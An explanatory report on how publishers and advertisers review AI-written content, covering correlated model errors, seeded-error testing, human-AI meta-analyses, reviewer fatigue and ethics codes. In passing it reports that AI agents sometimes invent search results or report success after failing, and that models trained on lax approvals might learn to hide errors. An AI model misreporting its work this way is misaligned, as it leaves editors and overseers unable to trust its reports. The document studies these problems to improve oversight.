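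AI models share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, so their errors also overlapped, but less.

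Newer models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A model that checks its own work is an especially poor second reviewer. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though they weren't told which model had produced them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside.

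Shared blind spots can also lead a checker to reject good work. Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an AI referee that favors papers agreeing with its own answer. When that answer is wrong, the referee filters out the papers that could have corrected it. In a newsroom, a checking model could similarly reject a reporter's accurate but surprising finding.

Han recommends varying the checks, by using another family of models or another source of evidence, rather than adding more of them. VG could check its headline system with a model from a different developer. For the Tucson summary, calling someone who attended the meeting would probably help more than a second reading of the transcript.

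### Where the base rate comes from

The 10% in the example is an assumption. A publisher needs to know its real base rate, which is the share of items that are faulty before review. This rate depends on what the publisher counts as a fault.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the 41,331 summaries with the articles, sentence by sentence. On average, the articles fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

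| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |

The base rate of errors is about 17% if an editor requires the source to support every sentence, but 2.5% if the editor objects only to contradictions. The researchers estimated that less than 1% of sentences were pure invention. Most of the other problems were loose wording or added background that tended to be accurate.

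These are rates per sentence, but editors approve whole summaries. The 90 hand-checked summaries had about ten sentences each. At 2.5% per sentence, up to a quarter of summaries of that length could contain a contradiction, or fewer if some contain several.

The audit is limited as a source of base rates. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of sentences, so mismatches were more common than the contradictions it was counting. The method also can't detect omissions. A summary that gave only the 6–0 vote in Tucson would score 100%, because the article would support every sentence in it.

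When the base rate of errors is low, most of a reviewer's flags can be mistaken. If 2.5% of 200 sentences are contradicted, 5 are faulty. The reviewer from the earlier example would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag almost 10 sound sentences, so about three in four flags would be mistaken.

### Ways to test reviewers

A publisher can estimate these rates in several ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
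|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Catch rate and false alarm rate | Whether reviewers catch real errors equally well |
| Blind re-review | Errors that the first reviewer missed | Errors that both reviewers missed |
| Correction log | What kinds of error people found | How many errors nobody found |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change or reject AI output | Whether they were right to |
| Outside audit | How many published items are faulty | How many errors review had already removed |

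Seeded errors are mistakes added to the material on purpose, so the tester knows the right answers. Peh and colleagues insert theirs with ordinary code after the AI has written its draft. The model had refused when they asked it to include a falsehood, and it sometimes explained why, which gave the test away. They plant omissions and unsupported additions, which are common in AI-written summaries, and include true but surprising statements to measure false alarms. A newsroom that does this with live copy also has to remove every seeded error before publication.

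Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches all of them, z(H), the z-score of the catch rate, becomes infinite, so Peh and colleagues calculate the catch rate as (catches + 0.5) ÷ (errors + 1), which gives 0.92 for five out of five.

An average can also hide the kinds of error that review often misses. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-made code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had the same model review them. In a fresh session, the model found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of results because its records could not be verified. Han also warns that a checker may do well on artificial errors but badly on those the writing model makes.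 One way to avoid this is to plant real mistakes from the correction log.

In blind re-review, a second person judges a sample of items without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 12 errors and 8 of those are the same. The estimated total is 12 × 12 ÷ 8 = 18, and since they found 16 different errors between them, about 2 remain. This calculation assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so the estimate is too low if they tend to miss the same ones. If the true total is 20, as in the earlier example, 4 remain.

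Correction logs can mislead more seriously. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions overwhelmed by AI-written submissions, Naito (2026) notes that such institutions observe only the errors they detect. Suppose the catch rate in the example falls from 60% to 30%. The log will contain 6 errors instead of 12, while the number that get through rises from 8 to 14. A manager who reads only the log will think the drafts have improved.

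Override rates have a similar weakness. The reviewer in the example flags 21 of 200 items, or 10.5%, which is close to the 10% base rate, but 9 of the flags are wrong and 8 faulty items get through. The same caution applies to Bergens Tidende's figure of one in ten summaries needing a fix. Incentives may also affect override rates. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may avoid overriding a system if they then have to file a report, while people in badly designed jobs may override it just to feel needed.

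An outside audit doesn't rely on the publisher's view of its own work, but auditors need to see a sample of unreviewed drafts as well as published items. Otherwise they can't tell whether a low error rate comes from good review or good drafts. If 10% of drafts and 4% of published items are faulty, review has removed about 60% of the errors. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, since a new version of the AI system or a change of staff could alter the result.

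## What happens when people review AI content

In 2024, two television journalists from local American stations spent four weeks turning news articles into short social media videos. They used ReelFramer, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that suggests characters for a story and drafts a script for them to act out. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, tracked the errors in the first filmed version of each video. Major errors required reshooting the whole video, and minor ones only part of it. Four of the six major errors and five of the eight minor ones came from the AI, and the journalists hadn't caught them before filming.

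The journalists can't have skimmed the scripts, because they had to speak the lines on camera. One script had a character talk about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists treated the AI as the expert because they knew news but had little experience making this kind of video.

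The study covers only two people and six videos. Twelve people had filled in the initial questionnaire, so the two who finished may not be typical. The researchers played the editor and judged which errors came from the AI. Both journalists used the tool for every script, which gave it many chances to introduce errors. They also rewrote about half of the text, but nobody counted the errors they removed, so the study can't show what share they caught. The nine AI errors the editor listed were faults such as empty dialogue, confusing character names and too few facts, and none was listed as a false statement. The study is good evidence that trained journalists can let an AI's nonsense through, but it doesn't show how often they do.

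The main part of the research followed five journalism students for 14 weeks. They made 26 videos. The AI accounted for 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones, or 76% of the total. But the students had used it for 77% of the videos, so these figures don't show that its scripts were worse than their own. One student wrote three scripts without the AI, and the editor found that all three lacked information. The most common major fault in the AI's scripts was a tone so positive that the news sounded like an advertisement. When the editor asked the students why they had kept odd phrases, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK".

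### People and AI together, and each alone

Hundreds of larger experiments have measured how well people work with AI, though few of them resemble a newsroom. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than write. The pooled results are expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly

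g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). By convention, an effect size (g) of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging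 when to overrule it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with almost no overlap in the studies. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone. The earlier analysis had given some reason to hope that this loss would disappear with newer AI because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, it found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

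| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The last figure is less certain than the size of the new analysis suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies now agree on the direction of the effect.

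### Is approving a draft a decision?

In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended (g = 0.19), a result publishers might find encouraging. But the creation figure rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no gain at all. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

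A publisher's editor who receives a finished AI summary creates little and chooses whether to approve it, send it back or reject it. Seen this way, sign-off is a decision task, and we can infer little about it from the gains people make when writing with AI.

This inference seems right for an editor who only signs off, but an editor who rewrites half the draft is creating again. Most of the decision experiments also differ from newsroom work. In them, the person and the AI answered the same question, such as whether a hotel review was fake. In a newsroom the AI writes and the editor judges, which is closer to a division of labour. The 2026 analysis links dividing the work with better combined results, although it can't show that the division caused them.

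Relative skill may also matter more than the type of task. In the 2024 analysis, results differed by 1.0 between cases where people were stronger than the AI and cases where the AI was stronger, but by less than half that between creation and decision tasks. A reporter at Bergens Tidende who checks a summary of their own story probably resembles the people who were good at identifying birds, while an editor who knows nothing about the subject is closer to the people guessing at hotel reviews.

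Even within writing, it matters whether the person or the AI writes the first draft. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* describes an experiment in which experts and non-experts wrote ads, which the researchers judged by their clicks on social media. Some participants used an AI as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the writing, while others wrote their own copy and used the AI as a "sounding board" for feedback. The sounding board improved the non-experts' ads. The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse, apparently because they stayed too close to its draft, an effect called anchoring. Editors who review finished AI drafts are in much the same position as those experts.

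### Human work on AI-made advertisements

Advertising researchers can test people's contribution to AI content on a large audience by running many versions of an ad and counting the responses. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, by He, Huang and Meng, reports such a test for a shampoo brand on the Chinese social network Weibo in 2023. Employees wrote some posts alone and others with GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote a third group that nobody edited. Each post reached about 48,000 people. Among posts that didn't disclose who had written them, about 0.25% of viewers responded in each group, with no significant differences between the groups.

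Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a much larger experiment. They randomly paired 2,234 people with another person or with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked them to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write, edit and choose images, but only a person could submit an ad, so a person approved every ad. The participants produced 11,024 ads, and the researchers ran about 2,000 on X, where they drew nearly five million impressions.

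People working with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and submitted 50% more ads each than people in human pairs. Part of the difference in ads submitted may be because both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. On X, both kinds of team performed about equally. Since nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show what the agent added to a single person's work, or what the person added to the agent's.

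In the same experiment, people left more of the writing to the agent after praising its work. Its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points in the following minutes. Ads made with the agent also resembled one another more closely than ads made by human pairs, a similarity that a creative director approving one ad at a time could not notice.

Ads made by AI alone have done better than human-made ads in some studies and worse in another, but these results may not conflict, because an ad can attract clicks without selling much. In research that NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises, ads created entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while having AI modify the experts' ads brought no significant gain. In a *Marketing Science* study described in INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026),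 a carefully designed AI system also beat human designers in a live campaign. But in Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), human-made ads scored 11 points above a benchmark for predicted short-term sales, and AI-made ads scored 5 points below it.

People may add the most by choosing among AI-made images. *AI Disguise*, which analysed more than 16 billion ad impressions, found that AI-generated images drew more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. Paying a designer to reject the obviously artificial images might therefore be worthwhile, although the study didn't test this. People can also learn from AI-made ads without using them. *The Impact of Collaboration with AI Technology on Human Performance* (Cao, 2025) found that the writers in an experiment with 100 people wrote better ads after reading AI-generated ones.

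All these studies measure whether an ad appeals to people, not whether it is honest. A false claim about a shampoo might well make more people respond to the ad. A reviewer who removed the claim would be doing the job properly, even though the click data might show no benefit from the review.

### Why reviewers miss errors

An editor who sees the AI's draft first may become anchored to it, as the expert copywriters seem to have been. Automation bias makes the editor even less likely to question it.

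Careless human writers often leave clumsy sentences that make an editor suspicious, but a language model can write as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

Careful reading also seems less worthwhile when errors are rare. Suppose an editor reviews 20 summaries a day and 1% of them contain a serious error. The editor would see one about every five working days, and someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time. Each sound summary gives the editor more reason to trust the next, so the remaining errors can become harder to catch as the model becomes more accurate.

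Reviewers give each item less attention when volumes are large and deadlines are tight. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve a system's requests stop looking carefully at what they approve. They also note that people don't easily switch from automatic judgement to deliberate thought in the middle of a task. An editor who has just approved 19 acceptable headlines is badly prepared for a twentieth that needs ten minutes' thought.

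Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skills they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because operators get less practice as a system does more, which leaves them less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", though some of the evidence they cite is early or self-reported. Wang and colleagues saw no loss of skill among their students over 14 weeks, but say it might have appeared after a year.

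### Why longer workflows are harder to review

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction. An agent covering the Tucson council might find the agenda, fetch the transcript, choose the items worth reporting, write the summaries and add headlines. If it skipped the police item when choosing what to report, the editor would receive accurate summaries of other items and see nothing wrong.

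The editor could look at the agent's record of its work, but such records are long and technical, and the agent produces them faster than anyone can read them. They may also be misleading, because agents sometimes invent search results or report success after a failure, and later steps build on the mistake. Experienced programmers cope by assuming that an agent followed its plan. This saves time, but the assumption isn't always correct.

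Weak review could also make later systems worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, a model trained on those approvals may learn to write that way, which would make its errors even harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas a person supervising an agent has to follow a series of actions as they happen. The two television journalists adapted quickly, and their third videos needed no changes, but they had an editor who watched every video and pointed out the errors.

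### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that an AI wrote the text. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, a randomised trial in which researchers edited scientific abstracts, some written by humans and some by AI. Only some of the researchers were told which kind they had. Those who weren't told edited the AI-generated abstracts less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. Among those who were told, the difference disappeared.

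The difference closed mainly because editors made fewer changes to human-written abstracts once they knew a person had written them. Telling them that an abstract was AI-generated had only a minor effect. The trial also counted edits, not the errors that editors caught, so it doesn't show that they reviewed the abstracts better. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), found that editors improved abstracts mostly by replacing and cutting words, and that their changes didn't remove the overall differences between AI-generated and human-written text.

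Explanations of the AI's answer don't reliably help either. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence level made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and suggest that the effect of explanations depends on whether people later find out if they were right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

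Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared otherwise identical groups with and without it, so something else about those ten may explain the result. The idea is still plausible, because people can learn when to distrust an explanation only if they sometimes discover that it was wrong. Editors seldom discover this, because most of the errors they miss are never found. Seeded errors could provide this feedback if the publisher told editors each time which ones they had missed.

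Links to sources let a conscientious editor check a claim faster, as the intern at TV2 found with NotebookLM. But they may have the same weakness as explanations. If people take a citation as proof, an editor could feel reassured without ever opening the link.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. They cite earlier research in support but don't test the idea themselves, and they warn that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The sounding-board experiment, in which people wrote first and consulted the AI afterwards, is encouraging. An editor could do something similar without writing a whole article. Before opening the Tucson summary, the editor could look through the record of the vote and note the two or three facts that any fair account must include. That would take a few minutes and could well expose the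 missing condition.

Software can also flag doubtful passages. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so an editor using such a tool might have to deal with many mistaken flags. The editor might also read only the flagged passages and assume the rest is sound.

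Criticism from an experienced editor seems to help, but the evidence is thin. Every student's first ReelFramer video needed a complete reshoot. Later videos generally needed less work, though one student's third, fourth and fifth all needed reshooting. There was no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from practice rather than criticism. Freeman Magazine describes a field experiment in which a consulting firm gave ChatGPT to a random subset of 250 employees. Their ideas became more creative on average, but the employees who thought actively about how to approach their work benefited most. That skill may be worth teaching, but the experiment didn't test whether it can be taught.

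Other proposals would change the job instead of the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular work without AI, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. Some of these measures have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice when they are tired. Managers could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. But the same records could easily end up in performance appraisals, and reviewers who know this may learn to leave a draft open for longer without reading it any more carefully.

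## Ethical codes in news, advertising and entertainment

Measures such as breaks and independent approval help only if employers adopt them. An ethical code is an obvious place to include them, but codes seldom describe the reviewer's job in such detail. The two advertising codes discussed here specify when a company should label AI-generated content or have a person review it, but not how long a review should take or how many errors it should catch.

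### Newsrooms: banning AI or reviewing it

Some newsrooms ban AI writing altogether. The *AI Policy* of The A.V. Club, an American entertainment site, forbids features, reviews, lists, essays and any other editorial content written by generative AI. Staff and contributors may still use spelling and grammar checkers and administrative software. Human editors review every article, and writers are responsible for the accuracy, originality and quality of their work.

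Readers can understand a ban at once, and editors don't have to judge how much AI is too much. It is less clear which tools the ban covers. The policy doesn't mention transcription or AI summaries of documents that a writer then reports on, and some grammar checkers now rewrite whole sentences. The policy also sets no penalty for violations. Editors can't easily tell whether clean copy was written with AI, so the ban depends largely on writers' honesty.

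The Norwegian newsrooms that Reisjå and Løvlie studied allow AI if a person approves the result, so compliance depends on the editor's approval. A false AI summary would comply if an editor approved it after a glance, but an accurate one that nobody approved would break the rules.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines*, from July 2026, is a guide for newsrooms that are still deciding on an AI policy. Anika Collier Navaroli, who used to work on trust and safety at Twitter and Twitch, recommends that they agree on their values before drafting one. A newsroom that cares most about transparency, for example, would build its policy around it. Everyone interviewed for the guide agreed that a written policy isn't enough without training and some form of oversight. The advice is sensible, but it rests on the experience of people who write and run such policies, and nobody compared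 newsrooms that follow it with newsrooms that don't. Navaroli also points out that a policy gets little attention until something goes wrong, which makes its successes hard to count.

### The IAB's materiality test

The main American advertising code comes from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association with more than 700 member companies. The IAB (2026) published its *AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework* in January 2026 and version 2 in August. The framework covers news and entertainment only when somebody reuses them as advertising.

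Under the framework's materiality test, advertisers have to disclose AI use only where it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), version 2 divides the test into three questions. Could the ad mislead a reasonable consumer about its nature or origin? Does the AI affect how the ad presents the product, in a way that could influence a purchase? Does the content go beyond what consumers expect of ordinary advertising production?

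The IAB has applied the test to many common cases. Images and videos generated from a prompt need a label unless they are obviously unrealistic. Lifelike AI-generated people in leading roles also need one. Digital twins, which are AI replicas of real people, need one if the person is dead or appears in events that never happened. Retouching, cartoon mascots, background music and written copy generally don't need a label.

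Some of these rules seem to depend more on how the advertiser made an image than on whether it would mislead anybody. A retailer that generates pictures of its furniture from prompts must label them, however much people edit them afterwards and even if they show the furniture exactly as it is. A supplement company that photographs its bottles and puts them in an AI-generated gym doesn't have to label the result. This exemption makes some sense, because the photographed product is real.

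The IAB says a person must decide before the campaign whether an ad needs a label, and record the decision in the file's metadata. This is narrower than human review, because the IAB leaves the truth of an ad's claims to existing law and companies' existing legal checks. AdExchanger notes that the first version doesn't address how hard it can be to decide whether to label an ad. Caroline Giegerich, who leads the IAB's work on AI, told the publication that advertisers don't label every Photoshop filter, or the glue used in place of milk in cereal ads. In Marketing Brew's *IAB updates AI disclosure recommendations as legislation evolves*, she gives an easier case, in which a shopper buys an under-eye cream because of a TikTok endorsement, then learns that AI had produced the visible results.

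In very large campaigns, people don't have time to decide whether each ad needs a label. Cadbury, for example, made 130,000 different AI videos for local businesses in India. Version 1 excused advertisers from labelling AI-generated variants when doing so was "operationally infeasible". Under version 2, the advertiser sets the rules in advance and the software that generates the ads applies them. This removes a generous exemption, but nobody would notice if the software misjudged a particular video.

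Responsibility lies with the advertiser, the agency or both, and they cannot delegate it. Platforms may flag or reject an ad that lacks a required label. The IAB cannot penalize an advertiser that ignores the framework, which is voluntary and, in the IAB's words, "does not carry enforcement authority".

### The UK guide's levels of risk

The UK Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) sets out eight principles: transparency, responsible use of data, fairness, human oversight, societal wellbeing, brand safety, environmental stewardship and continuous monitoring. The human oversight principle calls for more review of ads that could do consumers more harm.

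The guide treats ads as high-risk if they concern finance, healthcare or gambling, target vulnerable people, or make claims about health, safety or how well a product works. These ads need several stages of review and a senior executive's approval. Ads that use a real person's likeness, with permission and disclosure, need one expert review and a manager's approval. General ads without likenesses need only automated screening and spot checks.

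A company can therefore follow the oversight principle and still publish most of its ordinary ads without anyone reading them. The guide describes minimum, better and best practice, and the minimum includes human review only for high-risk uses. This is reasonable, because reviewers have limited attention and should check a gambling ad before a picture of a lamp.

However, a company has to choose the level of review before it knows what the AI has written. If the furniture chain asks for a cheerful thirty-second script and the model adds that the sofa relieves back pain, the ad now makes a health claim and belongs in the high-risk group. The company will only discover this if somebody reads the script or a screening tool flags the claim.

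The guide creates no new rules and has no penalties. It applies alongside the UK's advertising codes, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces, and only asks companies to consider how they will show that they follow the guide.

### The sofa advertisement under both codes

The IAB's framework requires a label on the furniture chain's ad because its AI-generated presenter looks real, has the leading role and came from a prompt. The label must appear on the first frame and stay visible while she is on screen.

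The British guide is less definite. A company deciding whether to disclose AI use should consider, among other factors, whether viewers could take the presenter for a real person, but it might still leave the label off. Because the ad uses no real person's likeness, it would also normally fall into the lowest risk group and need only automated screening and spot checks.

If the chain replaces her with a digital twin of a well-known actress who has agreed to it, the IAB no longer requires a label, reasoning that viewers understand a celebrity endorsement to be a paid message. The Advertising Association's requirements become stricter. An expert must review the ad and a manager must approve it if the chain discloses the twin, and the ad becomes high-risk without that disclosure.

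Both approaches are reasonable. The IAB is stricter about the invented woman because its main concern is that viewers will mistake an invented person for a real one. The British guide is stricter about the actress because its risk levels give more weight to the use of a real person's face.

The law is similarly divided. New York's law on synthetic performers covers invented people but not digital replicas of recognisable performers. EU law requires disclosure of such replicas, and PPC Land reports that the IAB acknowledges this and tells advertisers in Europe to follow the stricter rule. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's guidance, a disclaimer may be necessary if a synthetic person seems to be giving an endorsement, according to a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz who helped to draft it.

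If the presenter tells viewers that she has owned the sofa for a year, an AI label doesn't make the ad acceptable under either code. The British guide rules out clearly deceptive content whether or not the advertiser discloses the use of AI. The IAB warns that disclosure doesn't exempt an advertiser from the laws against deception.

### A streaming service's rules

Netflix's *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, published for its production partners in August 2025, is mainly about rights and consent. Partners had to tell Netflix about any planned use of generative AI. Telling Netflix could be enough if the output didn't copy protected material, the tools didn't train on the production's data, the results were temporary, and AI didn't replace performances or union-covered work without consent. Otherwise, partners had to ask first. They needed written approval for anything that would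 appear in the finished programme or that involved an actor's likeness.

A screenwriter who wanted a model to draft the second act of a thriller would probably have had to ask Netflix first, since writing is union-covered work and a script isn't temporary. Netflix also had more power than a trade body to make people comply, because it was the customer.

| Code | Who reviews | What triggers disclosure | What it rules out | Who is responsible |
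|---|---|---|---|---|
| The A.V. Club | Human editors | No disclosure rule | All AI-written editorial content | The writer |
| Norwegian newsrooms | A person, before publication | Publishing without approval | Unapproved AI content with no notice | The publisher |
| IAB | A person, but only to decide on the label | AI use that could mislead a reasonable consumer | Nothing beyond existing law | The advertiser, the agency or both |
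| Advertising Association | Depends on the risk | Risk of harm or confusion | Clearly deceptive content, even if disclosed | Whoever the company designates |
| Netflix | Netflix, for riskier uses | Any planned use, disclosed to Netflix | Replacing performers or union-covered work without consent | The production partner |

### Are principles enough?

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading. Principles have influenced medicine because doctors have common aims, professional norms, proven methods and real accountability. AI developers lack all four, so the same principles may achieve much less in AI. Journalists and advertisers have some of these four conditions.

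Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Most AI developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that ethical decisions then become a competition between interests, because no one has the privileged place that patients have in medicine. Journalists are closer to doctors, since most would agree that their job is to inform the public accurately, but they have no fiduciary duty to readers. Advertising closely fits Mittelstadt's argument, because an agency works for a client, such as a furniture chain, and tries to persuade viewers on its behalf.

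Medicine has also had a long time to work out its norms. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study later led to more exact rules for research. AI developers come from many fields and have no such shared history. They can agree on "fairness" or "dignity" partly because each can understand the words differently. Newspapers and advertisers have older and more concrete norms, such as correcting mistakes and having evidence for sales claims. These norms apply just as well to a false sentence written by AI. They help less with the invented presenter, because advertisers have long paid actors to praise products they don't own.

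An ethical code also needs a way to turn its principles into rules for particular cases. Hospitals do this through ethics committees and detailed policies. Mittelstadt found no equally proven methods in AI development. Most work on embedding values in design had taken place in universities, and companies could drop the practice when it cost too much. Newspapers have editors, advertising agencies have legal reviews, and British advertisers can ask the Copy Advice service about an ad before it runs. But these procedures may not catch AI errors reliably. Experiments show that reviewers miss many of them, and few publishers have measured how many their own reviewers miss.

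Journalists and advertisers differ most from AI developers, as Mittelstadt described them, in their accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can carry on working. Journalists and advertisers have no licence to lose either, but regulators can hold them to account. The British press regulator IPSO can require its members to print a correction, although membership is voluntary. The ASA can have a misleading ad withdrawn, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can take deceptive advertisers to court.

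However, these bodies mostly judge what the public sees, so they hold advertisers accountable for misleading people but hardly ever for skipping a review. The ASA can act if the sofa ad is misleading, even if three executives approved it, but it has no reason to act if the ad is honest, even if the agency ignored everything in the British guide about human oversight.

Mittelstadt argues by analogy, which gives a reason to expect little from principles alone but does not prove that they must fail. Mittelstadt also concedes that principles have not been a complete success in medicine. The premise about accountability has weakened since 2019, because the EU now has binding rules for AI developers. The premise about aims still seems strong, especially for advertising.

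Two of Mittelstadt's other criticisms apply to the codes above. One is that voluntary principles give politicians a reason not to regulate, and the IAB's first version lists avoiding "regulatory mandates" among the benefits of early adoption. The other is that codes focus on individuals rather than the organisations that employ them. The A.V. Club makes each writer responsible for accuracy, but managers usually decide how many articles a writer must produce.

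### Does reading a code change decisions?

Few researchers have tested a code of ethics by experiment. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major professional body in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text.

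Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, several adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer could copy the employer's data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. In the hard-drive dilemma, 27 of the 29 students who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who hadn't. The result was the same when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the code.

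The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, with two groups of about 50 people, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more on a single question. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 28% of the students with the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study tested what a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did.

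A news story may have had more influence than the ethical code. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would have built the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. The comparison wasn't randomised, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that codes might work better if they included real cases.

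Studies of ethical codes in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list several that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found that codes had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture, but not when they merely existed.

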